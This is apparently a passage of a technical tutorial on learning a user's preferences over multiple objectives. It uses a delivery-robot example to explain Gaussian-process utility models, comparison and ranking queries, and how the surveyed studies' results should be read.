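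Whether the user prefers the mixture or E depends on what they are judging. If they judge the monthly averages, the mixture is worth 7 and E only 6.4. But on any given day the robot runs either B, whose worse score is 6, or C, whose worse score is 5. A user who judges each day separately gets 5.67 on average from the mixture, and would prefer E, which gives 6.4 every day.

The first user's utility is u(E[R]) and the second user's is E[u(R)], where R is the vector of total rewards from one run. Researchers call these criteria scalarised expected returns and expected scalarised returns. They are equal when u is a weighted sum, so the distinction hasn't mattered until now. Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with two commuters. One has a flexible employer, so an early arrival can make up for a late one. The other pays a fine for every late arrival, so each journey needs to go well.

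For the second kind of user, the value vector isn't enough. Suppose half of E's runs score (9, 5) and the other half (3.8, 9.8). The average is still (6.4, 7.4), but the worse scores are 5 and 3.8, so E is worth only their average, 4.4, to this user. Planning is also harder, because the best action depends on the rewards so far. If the robot has delivered plenty of parcels but handled them roughly, it should slow down, and if it has delivered few but handled them gently, it should hurry. Hayes and colleagues point out that this dependence invalidates the Bellman equation, the rule that lets many reinforcement learning methods consider future rewards separately from past ones.

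Zintgraf and colleagues assume that the user judges policies by their average results. Their software searches mixtures of the policies that are best for some weighted sum, so it could offer the robot's user an average of (7, 7) and would never need E. If the user won't accept a random choice between policies, the list has to include E.

### A distribution over utility functions

For users like this, the designer can replace the weighted sum with a different formula. Judging by the worse score is a simple case of the Chebyshev utility, which multiplies each score by a weight and takes the worst result. *One Step Preference Elicitation in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Ungredda, Marchi and colleagues, 2021) used this formula in a search for good designs. Shortly before the search ends, the user picks a favourite from a predicted Pareto front, and the software fits the weights to that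 choice. In simulations, this still helped when the user's real utility was a weighted sum, though apparently a little less. A wrong formula can evidently be useful, but the designer still has to guess which formula to use.

A Gaussian process avoids choosing a formula. It is a probability distribution over functions, under which the utilities of any finite list of policies have a joint normal distribution. Two ingredients define it. The prior mean, m(v), is the software's initial estimate of the utility of value vector v, and is often zero everywhere. The kernel, k(v, v′), measures how closely the utilities of two value vectors are related. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

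k(v, v′) = s² exp(−‖v − v′‖² / 2ℓ²)

Here ‖v − v′‖ is the distance between the two vectors, s sets how much utilities vary overall, and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation between two policies' utilities falls with distance. With s = 1 and ℓ = 3, the correlation is 0.78 for B and E, 0.37 for B and C, and about 0.0001 for A and D. An answer that raises the estimate for B will therefore tend to raise the estimate for E too, while an answer about A will hardly change the estimate for D.

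### Learning from comparisons

Gaussian processes usually learn from measurements of the function itself, but here the user only gives comparisons. Chu and Ghahramani solved this problem in 2005, and their model is still in use, for example in *User Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2025). It assumes that the user perceives each option's utility with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ, and picks whichever option seems better at the time. The difference between two such errors has standard deviation √2σ, so

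P(x over y) = Φ((u(x) − u(y)) / √2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the probit model, and its S-shaped curve is very similar to the logistic one. With σ = 0.5, the user picks an option that is better by 0.5 about 76% of the time, and one that is better by 1 about 92% of the time.

Bayes' rule combines this response model with the prior, but the result is no longer a normal distribution and has no convenient formula. The usual remedy is the Laplace approximation, which has two steps. The software first finds the most probable set of utilities, f, by minimising

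−Σ ln Φ((f(winner) − f(loser)) / √2σ) + ½ fᵀK⁻¹f

The sum runs over all the answers, and K is the table of kernel values for every pair of options. The first term is large when the utilities make the user's answers improbable, and the second is large when the utilities vary in ways that are unlikely under the kernel. The software then fits a normal distribution around the utilities that minimise the expression. The distribution is narrow in directions where the expression rises steeply and wide where it is nearly flat. Expectation propagation is a slower but more accurate alternative.

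The table shows the result for the robot when the prior mean is zero and the user has picked B over C and B over A. The estimates are on an arbitrary scale because comparisons reveal only differences.

| Policy | Worse score | Estimated utility | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.21 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| B | 6 | 0.56 | 0.83 | (current best) |
| C | 5 | −0.13 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
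| D | 1 | −0.14 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| E | 6.4 | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.23 |

### Expected improvement

The last column is one way of choosing the next question. Expected improvement is the average amount by which an option would beat the current best, counting zero whenever it falls short:

EI(x) = E[max(u(x) − u_best, 0)]

An option can score well because its estimate is high or very uncertain. D's estimate is slightly lower than C's, but D scores higher because the user has not yet compared it with anything.

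In 2008, Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh built this into a procedure for asking questions. After each comparison, the software compares the winner with the option that has the highest expected improvement. For the robot, it asks the user to choose between B and E. The user picks E, and E's estimate rises to 0.50, just above B's at 0.48. The lead is small because E is as close to C as it is to B, and the user has already rejected C. Still, the software has found the right policy, using an answer that would have left a weighted-sum model with no feasible weights.

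### Telling the model that more is better

The model in this example doesn't encode that the user likes speed and care. After the first two answers, its estimated utility for a perfect policy, worth (10, 10), would be 0.15, which is lower than its estimates for B and E, even though the perfect policy dominates both. The estimate is low only because the perfect policy is further from B, the one policy the user has praised.

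Zintgraf and colleagues tried two ways of adding this knowledge. The first replaces the zero prior mean with a linear one that gives every objective equal weight. For the robot, this would start B and C at 7, E at 6.9, and A and D at 5.5, before any rescaling. The model can still learn a curved utility, because the prior mean is only a starting point. The second adds virtual comparisons. Whenever the software selects an option, it also records, without asking the user, that the option beats an imaginary one with the lowest possible score on every objective and loses to one with the highest. For the robot, these imaginary options would be (1, 1) and (10, 10).

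They tested the linear prior mean and virtual comparisons on simulated users with five objectives, running each type of question 100 times. Each user's utility was a weighted sum of rising curves, some shaped like staircases and others like cubic functions, and the answers included a little noise. Both methods helped at first. With the linear prior mean, the software found good options quickly, but if it kept using that mean, its results eventually became worse than with a zero mean. Virtual comparisons did not have this drawback. The best combination was a linear mean for the first five questions and virtual comparisons throughout.

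This makes sense, because a linear prior mean is a guess about the user, whereas the virtual comparisons hold for anyone who prefers more of each objective. But they constrain the model only loosely, since they compare each option with two extreme points and not with its neighbours. Zintgraf and colleagues also had no principled rule for when to drop the linear mean, and switching after five questions may not suit other problems.

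### Learning a robot's reward

The same model can learn a reward for whole trajectories. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) describes each trajectory by a few features, fits a Gaussian process to the user's comparisons, and chooses questions by information gain. Only differences in reward affect the answers, so the comparisons can't determine the reward's absolute level. The method therefore fixes the reward at zero for one arbitrary set of features, which doesn't rule out any preferences.

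The researchers began with two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into a basket. When a simulated user's reward was linear in the features, a linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up. When the reward was quadratic, the linear model's results varied widely from run to run, and the Gaussian process did better. They repeated each simulation only five times.

They then asked ten people to teach a real robot arm a version of mini-golf. Each person gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot didn't know the scores or where the targets were, and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. A reward linear in speed and angle is always highest at an extreme, such as the hardest shot to the far left, so it can never be highest for a target in the middle, which is the same problem as with policy E.

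Each person answered 15 questions for each of three methods, plus five random questions that tested the predictions. They also rated the shot each method finally chose.

| Method | Test answers predicted correctly | Rating of final shot (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

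Even with well-chosen questions, the linear model's final shots had a lower average rating than those of a Gaussian process trained on random questions. This is useful evidence from real people, but a linear reward in these two features could not solve the task for most targets. An engineer who knew where the targets were could have added the distance to each one as a feature, and a linear reward could then have favoured any of them. The Gaussian process removed the need to design such features. The participants also had unusually clear preferences because they had scored the targets beforehand.

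### When the agent is still learning the task

A Gaussian process can also model the user in the bandit problem described earlier, where the agent doesn't yet know the value vectors. Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues (2018) proposed Gaussian-process Utility Thompson Sampling (GUTS) for this. *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits with Gaussian Process Utility Models* (Roijers and colleagues, 2020) developed it further. GUTS works like interactive Thompson sampling, with a Gaussian process in place of the weights.

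GUTS also skips two kinds of question. If the robot has run B and E only a few times each, their average scores may be too close to tell apart statistically. The user would then be comparing noise, so the software waits. It also doesn't ask when one policy's averages are better on every objective, since it assumes the user likes more of each. These checks matter more for a flexible model than for a weighted sum, because a misleading comparison can distort the estimated utility in one region, with no overall formula to limit the distortion.

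Astudillo and colleagues (2025), in *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, extended a related form of Thompson sampling to several objectives and proved that it is asymptotically consistent. This guarantee applies as the number of questions grows without limit, so it gives little assurance for a user who will answer only ten. The method outperformed several alternatives on two simulated tasks, fitting an exoskeleton to its wearer and designing a driving policy.

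### Finding the best policy or learning the whole utility

After three answers, the robot has found E but has learned little about the rest of the user's utility. For example, it hasn't learned that this user considers A and D equally bad. This is by design, since expected improvement chooses questions only about options that might be the best. If the engineers are going to replace the policies next month, an estimate of the utility that is accurate everywhere would be more useful.

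Dewancker, McCourt and Ainsworth (2016), in *Interactive Preference Learning of Utility Functions for Multi-Objective Optimization*, had this second aim because they wanted to learn the utility before knowing which options were achievable. They modelled the utility as a product of rising curves, one per objective, instead of using a Gaussian process. More of something good therefore never lowers the utility, and a curve with a sharp step can represent a minimum requirement. The software asks the user to compare the pair of options whose difference in utility is most uncertain, and the user may answer that the two are equal.

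They asked simulated users ten questions per objective and checked how well the learned utility ranked 10,000 random options. Scores (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation) were between 0.78 and 0.96 for users without strict requirements. For users with three objectives and at least one strict requirement, they were only 0.21 to 0.33, perhaps partly because such users are indifferent between most of the options. Random questions did about as well as chosen ones, and did better for simple weighted sums of three objectives. Choosing questions carefully helps less when the software has to learn the utility everywhere, because there are fewer regions it can ignore.

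An agent may not need to know which utility is right. *Multi-attribute Bayesian optimization with interactive preference learning* (Astudillo and Frazier, 2019) gives the example of a cancer patient whose answers fit several different utilities. The software could find a good treatment for each utility and let the patient choose from a short menu. Searching separately for each one would take too long when every treatment needs a slow simulation. The method therefore averages the expected improvement over all the plausible utilities and simulates the option with the highest average. In one test, placing three ambulance bases, learning about the simulated user brought no benefit because a small group of locations was good for almost everyone.

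Their tests used utilities with a fixed formula. The approach could in principle work with a Gaussian process, but it has to optimise over many sampled utilities, which can be slow when they have no fixed formula.

### The kernel and the number of objectives

A Gaussian process doesn't fix a formula for the utility, but its kernel does make assumptions about the user. If the length scale were 1, the correlation between B and E would fall from 0.78 to 0.10, and the robot would have to ask about nearly every policy separately. If it were 10, even A and D would have a correlation of 0.44, and the model would learn quickly but smooth over any sharp changes in utility. The user's utility has a sharp corner wherever the two scores are equal, which a squared exponential kernel can only approximate with a smooth curve.

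With this kernel, the choice of units matters again. If the company recorded speed in kilograms, doubling all the speed scores, the correlation between B and C would fall from 0.37 to 0.08, even though the user had not changed. The software therefore has to put the objectives on a common scale or learn a separate length scale for each.

More objectives make the problem much harder. With a length scale of 3 on a ten-point scale, each objective has roughly three stretches, and knowing the utility in one is little help in predicting it in another. That makes 9 regions for two objectives and 243 for five, while a weighted sum of five objectives has only four unknown numbers. Bıyık and colleagues assume a small number of features for a similar reason, and note that the computation becomes heavy with many. The software doesn't have to explore every region if it only needs to find the best option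 on a short list. For example, Zintgraf and colleagues applied their method to traffic control in Amsterdam with 11 objectives but only 75 settings to choose from.

One compromise is an additive kernel, which treats the utility as a sum of separate curves, one per objective. The number of unknowns then grows in proportion to the number of objectives. A sum of curves can't fully represent a user who judges by the worse score, because the value of extra speed to that user depends on the care score. But it can get close. If each score v has a utility of −1/v², adding the two utilities ranks E first, followed by B and C, with A and D tied for last, which matches this user's order exactly.

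### Can the user read the model?

Separate curves also have the advantage that the user can look at them. An ordinary Gaussian process gives a number for every policy but no simple explanation of why one number is higher than another. In *DT-PBO*, Leenders, Quadt and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a serious weakness in fields such as healthcare. They cite research in which people who saw explanations reached their preferred option faster.

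They replace the Gaussian process with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests such as "is care at least 6?". To choose a test, the software counts how many comparisons have the winner on one side and the loser on the other. It picks the test for which the winners fall most consistently on the same side, then repeats the process within each group. Each final group gets an estimated utility and an uncertainty, which the software can still use to choose its questions.

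On eight standard test functions with simulated users, the tree did worse than the best Gaussian-process method on two smooth functions, about equally well on three, and better on three with many peaks and valleys. It was also 10 to 400 times faster, but it struggled with smooth functions of more than about seven dimensions. In a further test using real people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, both models found a person's favourite in fewer than nine questions about 70% of the time. Both also predicted roughly 89% of unseen comparisons correctly, so the more readable tree seems to lose almost no accuracy for tastes like these.

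Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026), in *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*, used the tree to guide a search for new solutions and compared it with a method based on a Gaussian process. With five objectives and 20 questions to a simulated user, the best solution in the tree's final set was significantly better than the Gaussian process method's best in 52 of 80 cases and worse in 10. The tree's average solution, however, was worse in 55 cases and better in 9. The tree kept a wider range of solutions, so it was more likely to include an excellent one along with many mediocre ones. The results therefore reflect how cautiously each method narrowed its search as much as how well each model captured the user's preferences.

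A readable model can also be misleading. In a car design problem from the same paper, a simulated user wanted low weight, gentle deceleration in a crash and little damage to the cabin. After 12 questions, the tree's description of the best cars included a weight of at least 1,676 kilograms, wrongly suggesting that the user liked heavy cars. Quadt and colleagues explain that extra weight allows better results on the other two objectives. The tree is built without assuming that users want each objective to improve, and they suggest adding this assumption.

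The tree could produce the same kind of rule for the delivery robot. Given the user's three answers, it could split on speed alone, giving the rule that the best policies deliver between 5.7 and 7.2 parcels. That rule correctly picks out E, but the user might reasonably object that they have never wanted fewer parcels.

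## Pairs, rankings and other forms of question

In most of the questions so far, the user chooses between two options, so each answer gives the software at most one bit of information. A user looking at several policies could also name a favourite, sort them into groups, rank them all, or say how much better one is than another. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) describes how a robot can learn from several of these kinds of answer.

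### What each answer rules out

Suppose the delivery robot's user, whose weight on speed is 0.6, ranks the original four policies B, C, A, D from best to worst. The software only has to record the comparisons between neighbours in this list, because the other three, such as B over D, follow from them. B over C means w is at least 0.5, C over A means w is at most 0.62, and A over D doesn't narrow the range further. In general, a ranking of n options gives n − 1 comparisons between neighbours, which imply all n(n − 1)/2 comparisons between pairs.

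Clusters and top-k lists lie between a pair and a full ranking. For clusters, the user picks a favourite and sorts the rest into a better group and a worse one, without ordering the options inside each group. For a top-k list, the user ranks the best k options and leaves the others unordered.

| Question | Answer when w = 0.6 | Feasible w afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| B or C? | B | 0.5 to 1 |
| Which of the four is best? | B | 0.5 to 0.71 |
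| Favourite and two groups | B, then A and C, then D | 0.5 to 0.71 |
| Top two | B, then C | 0.5 to 0.62 |
| Full ranking | B, C, A, D | 0.5 to 0.62 |

There are 24 ways to rank four options, so a ranking could provide up to log₂ 24 bits, or about 4.6. For this robot it provides less, because the borders at 0.2, 0.36, 0.5, 0.62 and 0.71 divide the possible weights into six intervals, each with its own ranking. A user whose preferences follow a weighted sum can therefore give only six of the 24 rankings. For example, no such user would put A first and D second.

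Ranking also takes more work from the user. Sorting four options by comparing pairs can take five comparisons, whereas the software can find the best of these policies with two questions. Counting a ranking as one question therefore understates the user's work.

### Allowing for errors in a ranking

The usual response model for rankings is the Plackett–Luce model. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the user picks a favourite from all the options, then a favourite from those that are left, and so on. If u₁ is the utility of the option the user ranks first, u₂ that of the second, and so on down to uₙ, the probability of the ranking is

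P = [e^(βu₁) / (e^(βu₁) + … + e^(βuₙ))] × [e^(βu₂) / (e^(βu₂) + … + e^(βuₙ))] × …

With two options, this is the logistic model for pairs. The first factor alone gives the probability that the user picks a particular option as their favourite. The software can use the whole product in Bayes' rule, as it does with pairs.

When β is 1, the robot's user puts B first with probability 0.48, then picks C from the remaining three with probability 0.51, then picks A over D with probability 0.86. The product is 0.21, so this user gives their true ranking about one time in five. The most likely mistakes are swapping A and C (18%) and swapping B and C (15%), both pairs with similar utilities.

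Rankings can also reveal that answers come from different types of user when pairwise comparisons can't. Suppose half of the answers come from someone with w = 0.85, who ranks the policies A, B, C, D, and half from someone with w = 0.1, who ranks them D, C, B, A. If the software asks about one pair at a time and doesn't know who is answering, every question gets a 50–50 split, just as it would if the answers were random. If it asks for rankings, it gets only those two orders. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, use rankings to learn several sets of weights at once, along with how common each is. They prove that rankings of six trajectories are enough to separate two types of user in almost all cases, given unlimited answers that follow the Plackett–Luce model.

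The model can apply even when the user never ranks anything. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025) let users adjust targets and limits instead. A doctor planning radiation treatment might aim to cover 95% of a tumour and accept no less than 90%. When the doctor moves one of these bounds, the software ranks the treatment plans by their distance from its new position, on the assumption that the doctor prefers the closest. That seems risky. If the robot's user raised the minimum care score to 6, the same rule would rank the policies B, C, D, A, although this user likes A much better than D.

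### Information per minute

In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a different task, teaching software to tell positive words from negative ones, and weighed how much information an answer gives against how long it takes. They timed people answering three kinds of question, then simulated the learning with annotators based on human data.

| Question | Seconds per answer | Answers needed for 75% accuracy | Total time |
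|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four words and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark the last positive one | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needed by far the fewest answers, but each answer took longer, so ranking took slightly more time in total than picking one word. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues therefore propose choosing the question with the highest expected information per second, which cut simulated learning time by more than 57% compared with labelling alone.

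The times would be different for policies, because people can read a word at a glance but may need a minute to watch a robot's run. When watching takes most of the time, asking the user for a full ranking of runs they have already seen adds relatively little time.

### Rankings with simulated and real users

Zintgraf and colleagues compared pairs, rankings, clusters and top-k lists, using a Gaussian process to model the user's utility. In every form, the software adds one new option per round. With rankings, the user inserts the new option into a growing list and may rearrange the rest, whereas with pairs the user compares it only with the previous winner.

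Simulated users with five objectives reached higher utility with rankings, clusters or top-k lists than with pairs after the same number of rounds. Ranking was generally best, though its lead over clusters and top-k lists was not significant when the users made large errors. Zintgraf and colleagues think rankings help because the model also learns how the options below the top one compare with each other. In their view, this improves its estimate of the whole utility function, which helps it choose better options to show next.

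They also recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to choose between job offers, which differed in salary, days of working from home and length of probation. Each participant read a description of somebody's preferences and answered on that person's behalf. In the one minute allowed for each form of question, participants answered about 15 pairwise questions but only 8 to 10 rankings or clusters. All the forms led to similar utility. Participants liked ranking best, although slightly more of them found it too much effort, and they liked clustering least. They most often felt that the software understood them when it asked about pairs.

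The advantage of ranking disappeared partly because the simulations compared the forms after equal numbers of questions, while people had equal time, in which they could answer more pairs. The simulated users were also unrealistically diligent. In every round they judged all the options again, with fresh errors, and the software kept all the results. A ranking of ten options therefore produced nine new comparisons, which helped to average out the errors. A real person adding a tenth job to a list would probably leave the other nine where they were. The job task was also simpler, with three attributes instead of five objectives, so there may have been less to gain from a better model.

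The simulations couldn't have predicted that people would dislike clustering, because simulated users don't find questions tedious. The simulated users formed their groups with a standard clustering algorithm, a choice that Zintgraf and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary.

A study of 50 people can show that one form of question is much more popular than another, but it can't reliably detect small differences, because a result of 50% in a sample this size has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The utility scores also depended partly on how well people had understood somebody else's preferences, a limitation that no form of question can remove.

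The final test involved two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam, who used their own preferences and stopped when they were satisfied.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Pairs, then rankings | Rankings, then pairs |
| Pairwise questions | 22 in 4 min 6 s | 20 in 2 min 37 s |
| Ranking questions | 8 in 1 min 43 s | 12 in 6 min 14 s |

Both experts needed about half as many rankings as pairs, whichever form came first, and both preferred ranking. Each spent longer on the first form, presumably because they were still getting to know the traffic settings. Their combined time was slightly shorter for pairs than for rankings. The experts chose the same setting when they ranked and different ones when they compared pairs. This might mean that ranking is more reliable, but two experts can want different things, and nobody knows which setting was best for either. The test shows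 that professionals can use the tool on a real problem and like it, but two people are too few to show which form is faster.

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tests an interface for comparing several behaviours at once against an ordinary pairwise one. Expert users spent 21 minutes with each. The policies trained on their answers earned an average reward of 1,043 with the group interface and 648 with the pairwise one. The difference is large, but the group interface did better in only seven of the ten sessions, and it would do at least that well 17% of the time if the two were equally good.

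### How much better?

A user who prefers B to C might add that B is only slightly better. Suppose the software takes "slightly" to mean a difference of less than one point. The difference between B and C is 6w − 3, so w must be between 0.5 and 0.67. B is the best policy throughout that range, so the software can choose it without asking a second question. But if this user says "slightly" for any difference under two points, w could be as high as 0.83, and the best policy might be A.

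Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, replace words with a slider that runs from −1 (strongly prefer y) to 1 (strongly prefer x). They assume that a user who makes no errors sets it to

ψ = (u(x) − u(y)) / αδ

where δ is the largest difference in utility between any two options, and α is the fraction of δ at which the user pushes the slider all the way. Larger differences also give 1 or −1.

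For our user, the largest difference is 2.6, between B and D. If α is 1, they set the slider to 0.6/2.6, or about 0.23, when comparing B with C. From a simple choice, the software would learn only that w is above 0.5, but from the slider position it can solve for w and get 0.6. But a user with w = 0.56 and α = 0.7 would put the slider in almost the same place, so the software has to learn α along with the weights.

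In simulated driving with ten features, Wilde and colleagues compared the slider with a question that had three answers: the first option, the second, or about equal. They scored how closely the learned weights matched the true ones, with 1 for a perfect match. After 20 questions chosen by information gain, the score was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with the three-answer question. With random questions, the scores were 0.75 and 0.64, so using the slider helped about as much as choosing questions by information gain.

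Wilde and colleagues then asked 32 people, in two experiments, to teach a robot how to serve a drink. The rewards learned from slider answers predicted further answers significantly better than those learned from the three-answer question, although the main test also used the slider, which may have favoured it. People did not rate the resulting behaviour higher, and they found the three-answer question slightly easier. They also used the slider much less precisely than the simulated users. Wilde and colleagues set the standard deviation of the errors to 0.1 in the simulations but 0.35 for people. With errors that large, our user would put the slider on the wrong side more than a fifth of the time when comparing B with C.

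Zintgraf and colleagues decided against asking for degrees of preference because they regard preferences as an ordering by nature and thought the risk of misreading the numbers was too high. The drink study gives their decision some support, since knowing the degrees improved predictions but did not clearly improve the robot's behavior.

Software can also measure how much better one policy is than another by asking the user only to choose between options. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) does this by mixing a policy with doing nothing, which is worth zero on every objective. The robot's user might choose between D every day and B on half the days, with no deliveries on the others. D is worth 4.6 to them and the mixture 3.6, so they choose D. If the share of days with B rises to 75%,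 the mixture is worth 5.4 and they choose it instead. The software keeps adjusting the share until the user has no preference between the two, which happens at about 64%. D is therefore worth about 64% as much as B, and only w = 0.6 gives that ratio. This method takes several answers instead of one, but the user never has to put a number on a preference.

### Judging one policy at a time

The user can also judge a policy without comparing it with anything, for example by giving it a score from 1 to 10. (Bound queries, which ask whether a reward is at least some amount, also concern one thing at a time.) Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *IMO3*, ask the simplest version of this question, whether a policy is acceptable. They chose it because companies often work this way, testing a new version of a system and then accepting or rejecting it. Their response model is

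P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

The utilities for the robot's user run from 4.6 to 7.2, so under this model every policy has at least a 99% chance of being acceptable, and the answers would be almost useless. The model makes more sense if the user measures utility from a baseline, such as the system now in use, which is how Wang and colleagues suggest reading it. With a baseline of 6, B is acceptable 77% of the time and D 20%. But the software then depends on a standard in the user's head, which may rise as they see better policies. A comparison doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the difference in utility.

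*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out that different people also mean different things by the same score. In a study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants used the rating scale unevenly, and some used certain ratings for only one trajectory. The rewards learned from their ratings still worked nearly as well as those learned from simulated ratings.

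Ratings and comparisons can strengthen each other. Suppose the software keeps a separate estimate for each option, with no weights linking them. A high rating for B then changes only B's estimate. But if the user has already said that A is better than B, the same rating should raise A's estimate too. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* shows that after a longer series of comparisons, rating one option can reverse the estimated order of two others.

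### Comparing groups of runs

People usually watch runs rather than policies, and a single run may be unusual. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) show the user two groups of runs and ask which group is better. They tested this with a simulated household robot that searches for objects, and asked people to answer with a particular situation in mind, such as not waking a sleeping child. The table gives the similarity between the learned weights and the weights experts had chosen for each situation, with the number of answers in brackets. A similarity of 1 means the weights are in the same proportions.

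| Runs watched | One against one | Two against two | Five against five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | | 0.69 (5) | 0.72 (2) |
| 40 | 0.36 (20) | 0.79 (10) | 0.68 (4) |
| 100 | 0.36 (50) | 0.94 (25) | 0.86 (10) |
| 1,000 | 0.90 (500) | | |

Hwang and colleagues emphasise that groups need fewer answers. More strikingly, groups also did much better when people watched the same number of runs. Grouping may not account for the whole improvement, though. The software generated each group from similar weights, so the groups differed clearly, and after each answer it discarded the weights behind the losing group.

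Other people then saw the robot's final behaviours in pairs and picked the one that suited the situation better. They picked the intended behaviour 65% of the time when the robot had learned from groups of two, 59% for groups of five and 55% for single runs. Guessing would give 50%, so the differences are much smaller than the weights suggest.

### Showing a policy as a few runs

Shao and colleagues ask what the user should compare. They imagine one policy that produces good or bad runs at random and another whose runs are always mediocre. If the user sees one run of each, they will prefer the erratic policy whenever its run happens to be good, and their answer won't show how often its runs are good.

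With a weighted sum, this needn't matter, because answers about single runs still reveal the weights. But Shao and colleagues' method depends on comparisons between particular policies, such as the mixtures with doing nothing, so the user has to judge whole policies. Nobody could tell how safe a car is from the policy itself, which is a list of what to do in every state.

They instead represent each policy by a weighted trajectory set, a short list of runs with a probability for each. The policy must be able to produce every run on the list, and the weighted average of their returns must equal the policy's value vector exactly. With k objectives, the list never needs more than k + 1 runs, because by Carathéodory's theorem any average of points in k dimensions is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of them.

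Suppose policy B produces four kinds of run, each a quarter of the time, with (speed, care) scores of (10, 6), (6, 6), (8, 9) and (8, 3). The average is (8, 6). The first two scores have the same sum as the last two, so the software can move probability from one pair to the other without changing the average. If it moves all of it to the first pair, B becomes "(10, 6) half the time and (6, 6) half the time". With two objectives, the software can always shorten the list to three or fewer kinds of run this way.

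A real task can have far too many possible runs to list them all and then cut the list down. Shao and colleagues start with a list of one-step runs and cut it down to k + 1. They then extend each remaining run by a step, cut the list down again, and repeat until the runs are complete.

Showing the user a random sample of runs would be simpler, but the sample can miss rare events. If a policy crashes a car once in 10,000 runs, a sample of 100 has only about a 1% chance of including a crash, so a user who cares only about safety would probably see nothing wrong. If crashes are an objective, an exact set has to include a run with a crash, because otherwise the average number of crashes would be zero. It is less certain that people can make sensible use of a run marked "one in 10,000", and Shao and colleagues offer proofs but no user study.

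The sets preserve the average but not the spread. In the example, the software could also have moved all the probability to the other pair and described B as "(8, 9) half the time and (8, 3) half the time". That description suggests a robot that is sometimes rough, while the original suggests one that is always fairly careful. A user who judges by a weighted sum of averages would give the same answer to both, but a real person might not.

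The difficulty appears in Shao and colleagues' own example, where a drive to the airport takes 40 minutes 90% of the time and three hours the other 10%, while the subway always takes an hour. The drive averages 54 minutes, so the model predicts that someone who cares only about time will drive. Most people with a flight to catch would surely take the subway. The weighted set gives them the information to make that choice, but the software would wrongly infer from it that they dislike short journeys.

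### Ranking the objectives

The user could also skip the policies and rank the objectives by importance. This looks very efficient, because k objectives have k! possible orders, and by symmetry each order leaves 1/k! of the possible weights. For the robot, ranking speed first leaves half of the weights, but with five objectives a single ranking would leave only 1/120 of them.

However, an objective's importance depends on its range, as it does when people state weights directly. Suppose only A and B are available, so speed ranges from 8 to 10 and care from 1 to 6. For our user, going from the worst speed to the best is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points, and going from the worst care to the best is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2 points. Care matters more to this choice, even though speed has the higher weight. A user who says "speed first" might be comparing one more parcel with one more point of care, comparing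 these two policies, or thinking about deliveries in general.

Stating the ranges removes the ambiguity. With all four policies available, both objectives run from 1 to 10, so the software could ask whether the user would rather raise speed from 1 to 10 or care from 1 to 10, leaving the other at 1. The results would be (10, 1) and (1, 10), which are policies A and D, so a clear question about the objectives is an ordinary comparison of two options.

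In *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries*, Cao, Shi and Shroff (2026) learn from rankings that people give without being asked. Someone who requests a "cheap and clean hotel" has named their top two objectives, and a language model can extract these from the request. The software then applies the Plackett–Luce model, using the objectives' weights in place of the options' utilities.

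Cao and colleagues prove that such rankings can't guarantee the best choice, however many the user gives. In their model the weights don't have to add up to one, and adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probability of every ranking unchanged. Weights of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.1) therefore produce the same rankings equally often. But the robot's best policy is B with the first weights, by 7.2 to 6.4, and A with the second, by 3.1 to 3.0. To solve this, they combine the rankings with feedback on how much the user liked the options received.

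Requiring the weights to add up to one would remove this ambiguity, since only (0.6, 0.4) would then fit. But the software would still have to infer the gap between the weights from how often the user changes their mind about the order. A user who says "speed first" every time reveals only that w is above 0.5.

Hwang and colleagues tried a looser version of the same idea, in which ChatGPT turned a written description of the situation into weights. People picked the intended behaviour 60% of the time, more often than with 50 pairwise comparisons but less often than with groups of two. Their instructions to ChatGPT defined each objective and asked for the most important one to have a much higher weight than the least important. The instructions didn't give the range of each objective, so ChatGPT had to estimate how much a weight would change the robot's behaviour.

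## What the methods assume about a consistent user

The methods described so far use five response models to interpret a user's answers. The table shows how often the user with w = 0.6 would make a mistake under each model. For this user, A is worth 6.4, B 7.2, C 6.6 and D 4.6.

| Response model | "A or C?" (0.2 apart) | "B or C?" (0.6 apart) | "B or D?" (2.6 apart) | Methods that use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
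| Never wrong | 0% | 0% | 0% | Interactive Value Iteration, minimax regret |
| Fixed error rate of 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | The regret method of Wilde and colleagues |
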